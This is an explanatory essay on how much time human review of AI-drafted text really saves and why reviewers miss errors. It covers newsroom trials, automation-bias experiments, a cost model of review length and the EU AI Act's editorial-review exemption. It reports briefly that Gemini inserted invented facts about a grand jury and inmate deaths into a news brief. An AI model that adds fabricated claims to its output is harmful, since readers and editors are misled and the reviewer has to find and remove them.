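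Sports and community briefs took Agcaoli less than five minutes to produce and fact-check. He spent about ten minutes checking technical claims in briefs on science or infrastructure, and political and legal briefs took at least ten minutes to fix. For example, Gemini added false details about confidential records, inmate deaths and a grand jury to a simple notice of a procedural hearing involving the San Mateo County sheriff. A second editor spent more than eight minutes removing them. The agency concluded that its fact-checking standards left "little or no time saved".

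It didn't publish how long a person takes to write such a brief, so W is unknown. If a reporter can write a legal brief in ten minutes, using AI was probably slower for those items. If it takes half an hour, AI may have saved time even on those, though someone would still have had to catch the invented grand jury.

The main difference between the two newsrooms is what the checker already knew. In Bergen, the reporter had just written the story, and everything in the summary should also be in it, so the reporter only had to compare the two. Agcaoli started with a few verified facts in a calendar entry and instructed Gemini to add background from the internet. Each added sentence was a new claim he had to trace, on subjects as different as court procedure and the physics of buckling pavement.

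*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper about AI in scientific research, makes the same point more generally. How long a check takes depends on how new the material is to the checker, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what happens if the result is wrong. The length of the text doesn't predict checking time well. Trattner adds that a narrow task may also produce fewer errors, and that the Norwegian timings can't separate this effect from the effect of the reporter's knowledge.

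CNET's editors were probably in a position more like Agcaoli's. They may well have known about loans and savings accounts, but they hadn't done the research for the drafts, which seem to have come without source links.

### Timed studies

Hardly anyone has independently tested Red Ventures' finding that AI copy takes longer to edit than human copy. The closest test is a randomized trial by Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025). They paid researchers to edit abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and others by a language model, until the abstracts were good enough to submit. When the editors didn't know the source, they changed the AI-written abstracts less, often because they found them more readable. They changed both kinds about equally when they knew the source.

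Hazra and colleagues measured the amount of editing, not the time it took, so their result may not contradict Red Ventures even though it seems to. A checker can spend ten minutes confirming that a figure is correct and change nothing. An editor may also leave a sentence alone because it reads well, whether or not it is true. The same caution applies to counts of how much doctors change in AI-drafted messages to patients.

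Most studies that timed both the AI's work and the human check come from outside newsrooms. The largest saving is in data extraction, a medical task in which reviewers copy details such as sample sizes and results out of published studies. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, human reviewers took 36 minutes on average. The chatbot took 27 seconds and a person then needed 13 minutes to review its answers, a little over a third of the time in total. The chatbot's answers matched the human reviewers' about 90% of the time overall, but only 77.5% on statistical results.

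*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a smaller saving on a similar task. Two medical researchers took 83 seconds per item with AI suggestions and 114 without them. Their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85, which suggests they did not save the time by skipping checks. But the sample was only two people, and they recorded their own times. In both studies the checker had the source at hand and a short answer to compare with it, which are about the easiest conditions for checking.

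People writing prose saved much less. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), the median participant finished a short essay in 213 seconds with an AI assistant and 237 without, about 10% faster. Participants took only about a quarter of their text from the AI and spent nearly two minutes not writing while its suggestions were on the screen. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants were rewarded for quality or originality and wrote for 18.6 minutes with AI and 20.6 without, also a saving of about 10%. Neither task required a line-by-line fact-check, which would have added to A.

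How much repair a draft needs also depends on its quality. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) used two kinds of AI draft for audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. A professional describer reviewed samples of both. The drafts from the more careful system were imperfect, but an editor could correct them in place. The rough drafts had so many overlapping descriptions that an editor would probably have to delete everything and start again.

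An editor who sees at once that a draft is bad loses little time by throwing it away. A draft that looks nearly right wastes more time, because the editor may work on it for half an hour before giving up, and then someone still has to write the article.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, calculated what this does to the total. By their own estimates, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its attempt 90 times faster than a person, in about four and a half minutes. The calculation assumes that an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task from scratch unless the model's version was better than a human's. GPT-5's version won 39% of the time, so the expected time is

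4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

A model that is 90 times faster at generating therefore makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the same calculation gives 464 minutes, an hour more than doing the work without AI.

The calculation underrates the models in one respect, because a version that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Other experts rated a set of GPT-5's losing attempts, most often as acceptable but subpar. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time needed to review a human's work. If that review also took 109 minutes, and redone tasks needed it too, a task would take 513 minutes with a human alone and about 426 when GPT-5 tried it first. The speedup would rise to 1.2, but trying GPT-4o first would still be slower than using a human alone.

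Today's best models are much stronger than either of these, but review time limits how much time they can save. As Lijo points out, even an instant model that was never wrong could make this process at most 3.7 times faster (404 divided by 109). For a larger speedup, the expert would have to review faster or review less of the output.

### Surveys of rework

Two surveys are often cited as evidence that correcting AI output uses up the time it saves. Both rely on people's own estimates, and neither directly compared correcting AI output with doing the work without AI.

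Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, announced that people lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to fixing its output. Its full report, *Beyond Productivity*, puts the figure at 37%. In November 2025 a research firm surveyed 3,200 people at large organizations, who estimated how many hours a week they saved by using AI themselves and how many they spent correcting or rewriting poor AI output from others. Workday divided the second total by the first to get the 37%.

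The survey's question about lost time doesn't cover the checks people make on their own AI output, so the hours saved and the hours lost come from different drafts. The 37% therefore doesn't show how much of the time saved on a draft goes into checking it. Even at face value, it means people kept 63% of the time they saved. The report also describes one of its figures inconsistently. In one place, it says 77% of a group of heavy users check AI output with more rigor than human work, and in another, with "the same or more rigor". The second wording could include people who check AI output no more carefully than a colleague's work.

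The other survey is about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is not good enough to use. *The hidden cost of workslop*, by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, reports that 40% of 1,150 American desk workers had received some in the past month. They estimated that each case took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. The researchers combined such estimates with the salaries people reported to estimate a cost of $186 a month per employee (Fortune, 2025).

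Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Jacobs that only about 20 minutes of the two hours people spent on each case was due to the sender's use of AI. In the formula, A is nearly two hours but A − H is about 20 minutes. If the sender saved more than 20 minutes by using AI, the two people saved time overall. The 20-minute figure depends on a guess about how long each case would have taken without AI, and the survey's definition of workslop excludes AI-generated work that was fine.

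The sender saves the writing time, but the recipient has to repair the draft. A sender who considers only their own time therefore has little reason to check it before passing it on.

### How much checking pays, and for whom

A publisher is in a similar position when readers suffer most of the harm from its errors. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this can shorten a review.

Someone decides how many minutes, t, an editor will spend on a draft, and each minute costs w. The draft contains n errors. After t minutes a share e^(−kt) of them is still there, where k measures how easily the editor finds errors. With k = 0.1, the editor finds about half of the remaining errors every seven minutes. Each escaped error costs the decision-maker L, for instance in complaints, corrections and lost search traffic. The total cost is

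cost = w × t + L × n × e^(−kt)

Another minute of review is worth paying for as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. The next minute prevents a loss of about k × L × n × e^(−kt), which shrinks as the review goes on because fewer errors are left to find. Setting this equal to w and solving for t gives the best length of review:

t = ln(kLn ÷ w) ÷ k

If kLn is no more than w, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

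Suppose a draft has three errors, an editor costs $1 a minute, and k is still 0.1. If each escaped error costs the publisher $100, the best review takes 34 minutes and leaves an average of one error in every ten articles. At $5 per escaped error, the best review takes four minutes and leaves two of the three errors.

Suppose an error does $100 of damage, but the publisher bears only $5 of it. The rest falls on readers, such as a borrower who believed CNET's rule about car-loan interest. The four-minute review then costs the publisher about $14 in editing time and its own share of the losses, and the 34-minute review costs it $34.50, so it prefers the short one. With readers' losses included, the short review costs $204 and the long one $44.

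In this example, the publisher can know that its drafts contain errors and still do best by ordering a quick look. That would fit the reports about Red Ventures, though nobody has shown that the company reasoned this way. L is plausibly low for a page that earns commissions as long as it ranks in Google. L probably rose sharply when Futurism started publishing the errors, and CNET then rechecked all 77 articles.

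With the best length of review, the number of escaped errors is w ÷ (kL), which doesn't depend on n, the number of errors in the draft. A cleaner draft therefore needs a shorter review, but just as many errors escape, until drafts are so clean that checking is no longer worthwhile. The table shows this for the same editor. An average of 0.3 errors means three errors in every ten drafts.

| Errors per draft | Best review if an escape costs $100 | Escaped errors | Best review if an escape costs $5 | Escaped errors |
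|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 min | 0.1 | 4 min | 2 |
| 1 | 23 min | 0.1 | none | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 min | 0.1 | none | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| 0.03 | none | 0.03 | none | 0.03 |

Lijo derives nearly the same result for drafts with at most one error, using a detection curve from 1940s search theory. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) calls this curve a common choice for modeling how workers find AI errors.

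Publishers who want fewer escaped errors can make checking easier, which raises k. If the draft comes with links to its sources and k doubles to 0.2, the careful publisher's review drops from 34 minutes to about 20, and its escaped errors fall by half. The $5 publisher's review gets slightly longer, at five and a half minutes, because each minute of checking is now more effective, and its escaped errors fall from two to one. CNET's plan to have the tool attach web addresses to its drafts would have helped in this way.

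It also helps if reviewers know where to look. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the share of output a person still has to inspect matters more commercially than accuracy. A reviewer can start with the answers that have the lowest confidence ratings, but can't rank them this way if the tool doesn't provide ratings. Agcaoli complained that Gemini didn't flag its risky drafts at Bay City News. In that trial, the subject of each item was a fairly good substitute for a flag. More than half of the calendar items were of the kinds Gemini handled well, mostly sports and community events, and the agency could have left the court hearings to a reporter.

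### Where real reviewers differ from the model

The formula requires the number of errors in a draft, which is rarely known. Suppose the editor believes drafts average 0.3 errors when they actually average three. The editor stops after 11 minutes instead of 34 and lets one error through instead of 0.1. The newsroom's timesheets show the $23 saved on editing but not the $90 lost to the extra errors.

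Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. The instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. In this part of the test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong one got through in 22.5% of all briefs.

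The reviewer also departed from the formula when Lijo varied the error rate and stated it truthfully. In 96% of these reviews, it looked up either nothing or everything rather than adjusting its effort gradually. The test doesn't directly show how people would behave, and they may be more inclined to check a little.

Using a single value of k is also unrealistic, because some errors are beyond a particular reviewer. Suppose one of the three errors concerns how loan interest works, and the editor doesn't know the subject. The best review at $100 per error is then 30 minutes, which catches nearly all of the other two. The editor would miss the third however long they kept reading, but the model would wrongly predict that another half hour would catch almost everything. CNET's $10,300 error could have been this kind of error if the editor checked only the arithmetic.

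A publisher that wants to stop checking drafts needs evidence that errors in them are rare enough. By Lijo's rule of thumb, it can conclude that fewer than one draft in ten has an error after thoroughly checking about 30 in a row and finding no errors. Those drafts all need to be for the same kind of task, so a good result on sports briefs would not justify skipping the check on legal ones.

The model also covers only one draft at a time, while faster drafting encourages people to produce more drafts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Similarly, a newsroom that used the time it saved to publish three times as many articles would publish half again as many errors, even if it halved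 the number of errors per article.

Finally, k may fall as the drafts get better. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare things, and a study by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose that drafts improve from three errors each to 0.3, and that an editor who now seldom finds any becomes half as good at spotting them. At $100 per published error, the best review time falls from 34 minutes to eight, and the average published article contains 0.2 errors instead of 0.1, even though the drafts have a tenth as many errors as before.

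## Why reviewers pass errors they were asked to catch

An editor can spend an hour on a draft and still leave a false sentence in it. Psychologists have studied such failures for decades, mostly in people who search images for tumours or weapons, and more recently in people who check AI suggestions. Few of the experiments below involve editors or articles, so their numbers don't apply directly to a newsroom, but they help separate several explanations that are easy to lump together as carelessness.

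### When rejecting a sentence creates work

Rejecting a sentence takes an editor more work than accepting it, because the editor then has to find the right fact and rewrite the passage. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference in effort makes people accept more wrong suggestions.

The researchers had 2,784 online workers check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each worker saw the table from the report and the suggested figure, and decided whether the figure was correct. One group only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other also had to type in the right one. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which were shown with a wrong suggestion.

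People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The effect was small. The paper's results section describes it as "a weak tendency", although the abstract makes it sound important. These people also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

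The experiment therefore supports only a modest link between the effort of correcting a draft and nominal approval. The extra work was also tiny, because the right figure was usually in the table on the screen. An editor who doubts a claim in a draft without source links might need 20 minutes to check it, and I expect that would be a much stronger reason to let the claim stand.

Beck and colleagues propose having one person judge the suggestions and another correct them. Der Spiegel's checkers already work somewhat like this, since they take doubtful claims back to the writer. But an editor who finds a problem in an AI draft usually has to fix it too.

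### Following wrong advice

Even when rejecting a suggestion takes no extra effort, reviewers may trust the machine too much (automation bias). *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

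These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from the good advice. Their accuracy without advice may have been well below 80%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice made them less accurate than at baseline.

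A newer experiment used written cases, which are closer to an article than an X-ray is. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The researchers used two versions of the estimates and deliberately made one version wrong. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up. The table shows how often people in each experiment were right.

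| Experiment | Readers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 91% | 89% |

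Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely, probably partly because the wrong estimates they saw were easy to recognize. Each differed from the sound estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points and appeared beside a description containing the findings that contradicted it. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents. Each group had only ten people, though.

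*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for nine people reading brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without it.

CNET promised editors "with topical expertise", and these experiments suggest that such expertise helps. It seems to help most when the reviewer can see evidence that contradicts the machine's output. An editor who has an AI draft but no sources can check it only against memory.

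### Staying close to a finished text

Anchoring is the tendency to stay near whatever answer came first. An editor affected by it would improve the draft's sentences but keep its structure and conclusions, even where they would have written something quite different from scratch.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot as much as they liked. Heavy chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users also more often said that the essay was not in their own voice, but they still submitted it. This is consistent with anchoring, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The essay question also had no right answer, so the experiment did not measure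 how well people catch errors.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with factual questions, tested a possible remedy by showing some people a model's arguments for both possible answers. After talking to the model, these people still moved towards its guess, but less than the others did. They moved by 1.07 in log-odds, a standard scale for changes in belief, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started out undecided would end up 74% sure of the guess instead of 83%.

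Beck and colleagues also tested whether workers' first impressions of the AI affected their later checking. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. People may need more than three examples to form an opinion of a tool, or they may already have one when they start.

### Fluent prose and lighter editing

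AI drafts usually read well, and a reviewer may take good prose as a sign that the writer knew the subject. The strongest evidence that people edit such drafts less is an experiment by Hazra and colleagues in which 297 people edited abstracts. Editors who didn't know the source changed about 245 characters of an AI-written abstract and 310 of a human-written one. They rated the readability of the AI-written abstracts at 73 out of 100 and the human-written ones at 68. The more readable they found an abstract, the more confident they were in their edits.

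The lighter editing of the AI abstracts could reflect laxity, or those abstracts could have needed less work. The verdicts of other researchers, who compared each edited abstract with the published original, favour the second explanation. They accepted 71% of the abstracts that began as AI drafts and 73% of those that began as human ones, a difference well within chance, so lighter editing didn't produce noticeably worse abstracts.

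Editors with doctorates, unlike the rest, changed the AI-written abstracts more than the human ones. They may have noticed problems that less experienced editors missed, or they may have stronger opinions about style. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't calculate what share of errors editors caught. I think the difference in editing is mostly because the AI-written abstracts read better, but the experiment can't rule out that false statements got through because they were well written.

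*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident, fluent language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

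People might miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, while their ability to tell the difference hardly changed. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers were not reliably less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published literature probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

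The shift was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Since most images contained no target, this feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. An editor who looks up ten claims in a row and finds them all correct gets similar feedback. If the comparison holds, carefully checking mostly accurate drafts could itself make an editor less suspicious.

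Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people who each looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. The researchers were surprised to find that mind wandering explained most of the extra misses in the rare-target group.

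This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding, but both may be right. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and without it people are less ready to say "nothing there." In a newsroom, the two problems call for different remedies. A reminder of how often the drafts are wrong might help an editor who notices an odd figure and decides it is probably fine, but an editor who has stopped taking in the words probably needs a break.

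Looking for a T is also much simpler than reading an article. A false interest rate has no fixed shape, and an editor who isn't comparing the text with a source can look directly at it without recognizing that it's wrong.

### Errors of omission

Reviewers can also overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as part of automation bias.

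Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured automation bias in ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI, but 39% when the tool was running and marked nothing. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images with the tool.

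The tool's false alarms didn't have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases where it wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. They could look at a marked spot and decide it was harmless, but when the tool missed something, they had no mark to check.

Another possible explanation is that readers had become less inclined to call patients back by the second round, which would produce both results. The AI round always came second, so the design can't rule this out. The drop from 71% to 39% also can't be taken as an estimate for an ordinary clinic, because the study used ten readers and a set of cases chosen to contain many AI mistakes. RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, publicized a study that found AI support improved radiologists' accuracy overall. A tool can improve overall accuracy and still make radiologists less likely to find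 the cancers it misses.

The same thing could happen with software that highlights doubtful sentences, because editors may check the unmarked sentences less carefully. Facts missing from the draft are probably even harder to catch. CNET's car-loan explainer, for example, left out the monthly repayments, so an editor who checked it sentence by sentence would have found no false statement about them.

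### When someone else is checking too

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect a colleague or software to catch what they miss. CNET's editors, for example, had a plagiarism checker, and at many publications the person who gives final approval relies on earlier checks.

This explanation has the weakest experimental support of those discussed here. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. In the attempt closest to a test of this explanation, two people worked together on the same search, and this didn't increase the number of rare targets found. The result doesn't show that anyone slacked off, because two people with the same biases would miss the same targets even if neither relied on the other. It does suggest that adding a second reviewer is less useful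 than it sounds, at least if both reviewers check the article in the same way.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Reviewers often catch the errors in AI output. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of a medical model called AMIE, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant made-up information. When they oversaw the model, they identified most of these errors, and cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the made-up information as mild. One example was a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention, which is fairly easy to catch with the report at hand. Because the 6.5% is based on what the cardiologists reported, it would leave out errors they didn't notice.

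Reviewers catch far more of the errors that are easy to see. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. CNET's $10,300 error was closer to this last kind, because the figure was right but the article misstated what it meant.

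About 1,230 of the workers had filled in a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more let more errors through, while the sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A newsroom that has the tool's keenest users review AI drafts may therefore be choosing the people least likely to find the errors, though a survey can't show that attitude caused the difference.

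Financial rewards have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10%, but their accuracy didn't improve. The bonus was small, few could win it, and a bonus doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the rules. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. The difference may be that the participants in that study already knew what they were looking for.

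Warnings don't seem to be enough to make reviewers catch errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The editors in the abstract experiment didn't edit more when Hazra and colleagues told them that an abstract was AI-written. They changed about 210 characters instead of 245, a difference that could be chance. They also changed the human abstracts less once they knew that a person had written them, which is why the gap between the two kinds narrowed.

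Reviewers can still miss AI errors after general training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who got sound advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on six written cases, while those who got wrong advice on three of the six scored 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

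Changes to the task itself look more promising. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of this research, people rely less on wrong AI answers if they have to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. An AI's explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone.

An editor could decide first by listing what an article on car loans has to cover before opening the draft. Comparing the draft with the list would also make a missing point about monthly repayments stand out.

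### Better models and fewer errors

As models improve, errors become rarer and each remaining one probably becomes easier to miss. In the 2005 figures, when 500 of 1,000 images contain a target, people miss 7% of the targets, or 35. When only ten images contain one, people miss three, but they would miss fewer than one if their miss rate had stayed at 7%. If reviewers missed errors at these rates, readers of an improved tool's articles would see far fewer errors, even though the reviewer would be about four times as likely to miss any given one.

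Better models may also change the mix of errors. If they mainly stop making simple slips, the remaining errors will be more like the ones that only 31% of the workers caught. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors while paying just as much attention.

Editors may also lose practice. An editor who finds one error a month has few chances to learn what the tool tends to get wrong. This worry is plausible but unproven, because most of the experiments here took a single session and none followed reviewers for the months or years in which such a skill might fade. The search studies offer some indirect support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also made them raise more false alarms, which in a newsroom would mean more time spent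 checking claims that turn out to be true.

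## What a statement of human review is worth to readers, publishers and the law

Readers can't see whether an editor compared a draft with its sources or only skimmed it. At most they see a review statement, a published line stating that a person reviewed, edited or fact-checked the text. Usually only the publisher knows whether the statement is true, and printing it costs almost nothing, however brief the review was. Readers may use it to decide how far to trust an article, and since August 2026 publishers in the European Union can use the same claim to avoid labelling AI-generated text.

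### What the wording promises

A publisher can use a review statement to describe a process, promise a result or name who is responsible. CNET did the first two when it told readers that an editor had reviewed, edited and fact-checked each explainer.

The A.V. Club, a culture site that forbids AI writing altogether, promises in its *AI Policy* that humans write its articles, which are then "reviewed by human editors". Any of the four editorial jobs, from line editing to final approval, would count as review. A mistake in an article doesn't prove the promise false, because an editor may well have reviewed the article and missed it.

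Fortune told readers in a note under some AI-assisted stories that an editor "verified the accuracy of the information before publishing". That is a promise of accuracy, so one wrong figure is enough to show that the verification failed. "Fact-checked" is more ambiguous. Readers probably take it to mean that the facts are right, but a publisher can defend it by pointing out that somebody checked them.

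The A.V. Club also holds each staff member and contributor responsible for the accuracy, originality and quality of their own articles, even though an editor reviews the text. Readers can easily confirm that a named person exists, and they know whom to contact about a mistake, but they can't tell from the name whether anyone consulted a source.

Some policies are written for staff rather than readers. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat AI output as "unvetted source material". Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* lists the AP's standards among those that other newsrooms consulted when writing their own. The AP's instruction is sound, but readers can't learn from it how a particular article was handled.

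None of these statements specifies which claims the editor checked or which sources the editor used to check them. A line such as "An editor compared every interest rate with the bank's published terms" would be much more informative, and a sceptical reader could repeat part of the check. Printing it would also be riskier if nobody had made the comparison.

### How readers respond

Surveys suggest that a promise of human oversight reassures readers only a little. In the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with different ways of producing news. They found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 62% with news made entirely by people. The first two options also differ in how much of the work AI does, so oversight may account for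 less than the nine-point gap between them. Only a third of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

AI labels can reduce readers' trust in a publisher. In an experiment by Toff and Simon, *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2023), people trusted news less when a label said AI had generated it, although they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or fair. Listing the article's sources largely offset the loss of trust. The experiment tested AI labels rather than review statements, but it shows why a publisher might pay to avoid a label, and that showing readers the sources may work better than telling them someone checked the article.

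### The European exemption

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to generate or alter text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that the text was generated or altered by AI. They don't have to do so if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and "a natural or legal person" (which can be a company) "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

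The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, did not change that date for published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the amendment delayed only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market, whose providers had until December 2. Publishers don't have to label articles they published before August 2, but the rule does apply to an article they generated in July and published in August.

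Public interest in the guidelines is a broad category that includes politics, public health, consumer safety, and economic or financial developments that people may debate. The guidelines give the example of an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. An explainer on how compound interest works might fall outside the rule, since it is hard to tie to any public debate.

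The Commission requires a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, merely having an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval" do not qualify. If the publisher uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

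This is close to a real review. The Commission doesn't list having enough time as a condition, but an editor who had two minutes for a long article could hardly have examined its substance. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

The exemption also doesn't require the article to be correct, so an error alone doesn't prove that the publisher should have labeled it.

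State Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic introduced the New York FAIR News Act in February 2026. The bill would require both human review and a label for news content substantially created by generative AI. Publishers could not avoid the label by claiming a review, but they could still meet the review requirement with a nominal sign-off.

### What a publisher has to show

The EU came close to requiring a record of each review. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice on how organisations can demonstrate compliance with Article 50 appeared in December 2025. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley, publishers relying on the editorial exemption would have had to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval.

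Lawyers for the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that editors already work under press law and professional ethics, and that making extra paperwork a condition of the exemption would allow "indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". They proposed that media outlets legally responsible for what they publish be presumed to exercise editorial control. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, similarly asked the Commission to take account, in the guidelines, of the strict editorial standards its members already follow.

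The final code, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), dropped the logs. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and outlines the staff and organisational measures for review. The code explicitly exempts them from documenting individual reviews.

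The Commission judged the code adequate on July 8, and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By November 18, 219 organisations, including the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas, had signed the section for those who publish AI content (European Commission, 2026). Signing gives a publisher a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, but it is not conclusive evidence. Organisations that don't sign must explain their measures another way and can expect more requests for information.

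The guidelines and the code therefore leave a gap, because a general policy is not a review, yet a publisher can follow the code without keeping evidence of whether an editor reviewed a particular article. If a regulator had asked about one of CNET's explainers under these rules, CNET could have produced its policy, the editor's name and a description of its workflow. The regulator would still have had to question the editor, or look for traces such as notes and browser history, to find out whether the editor had checked the car-loan figures.

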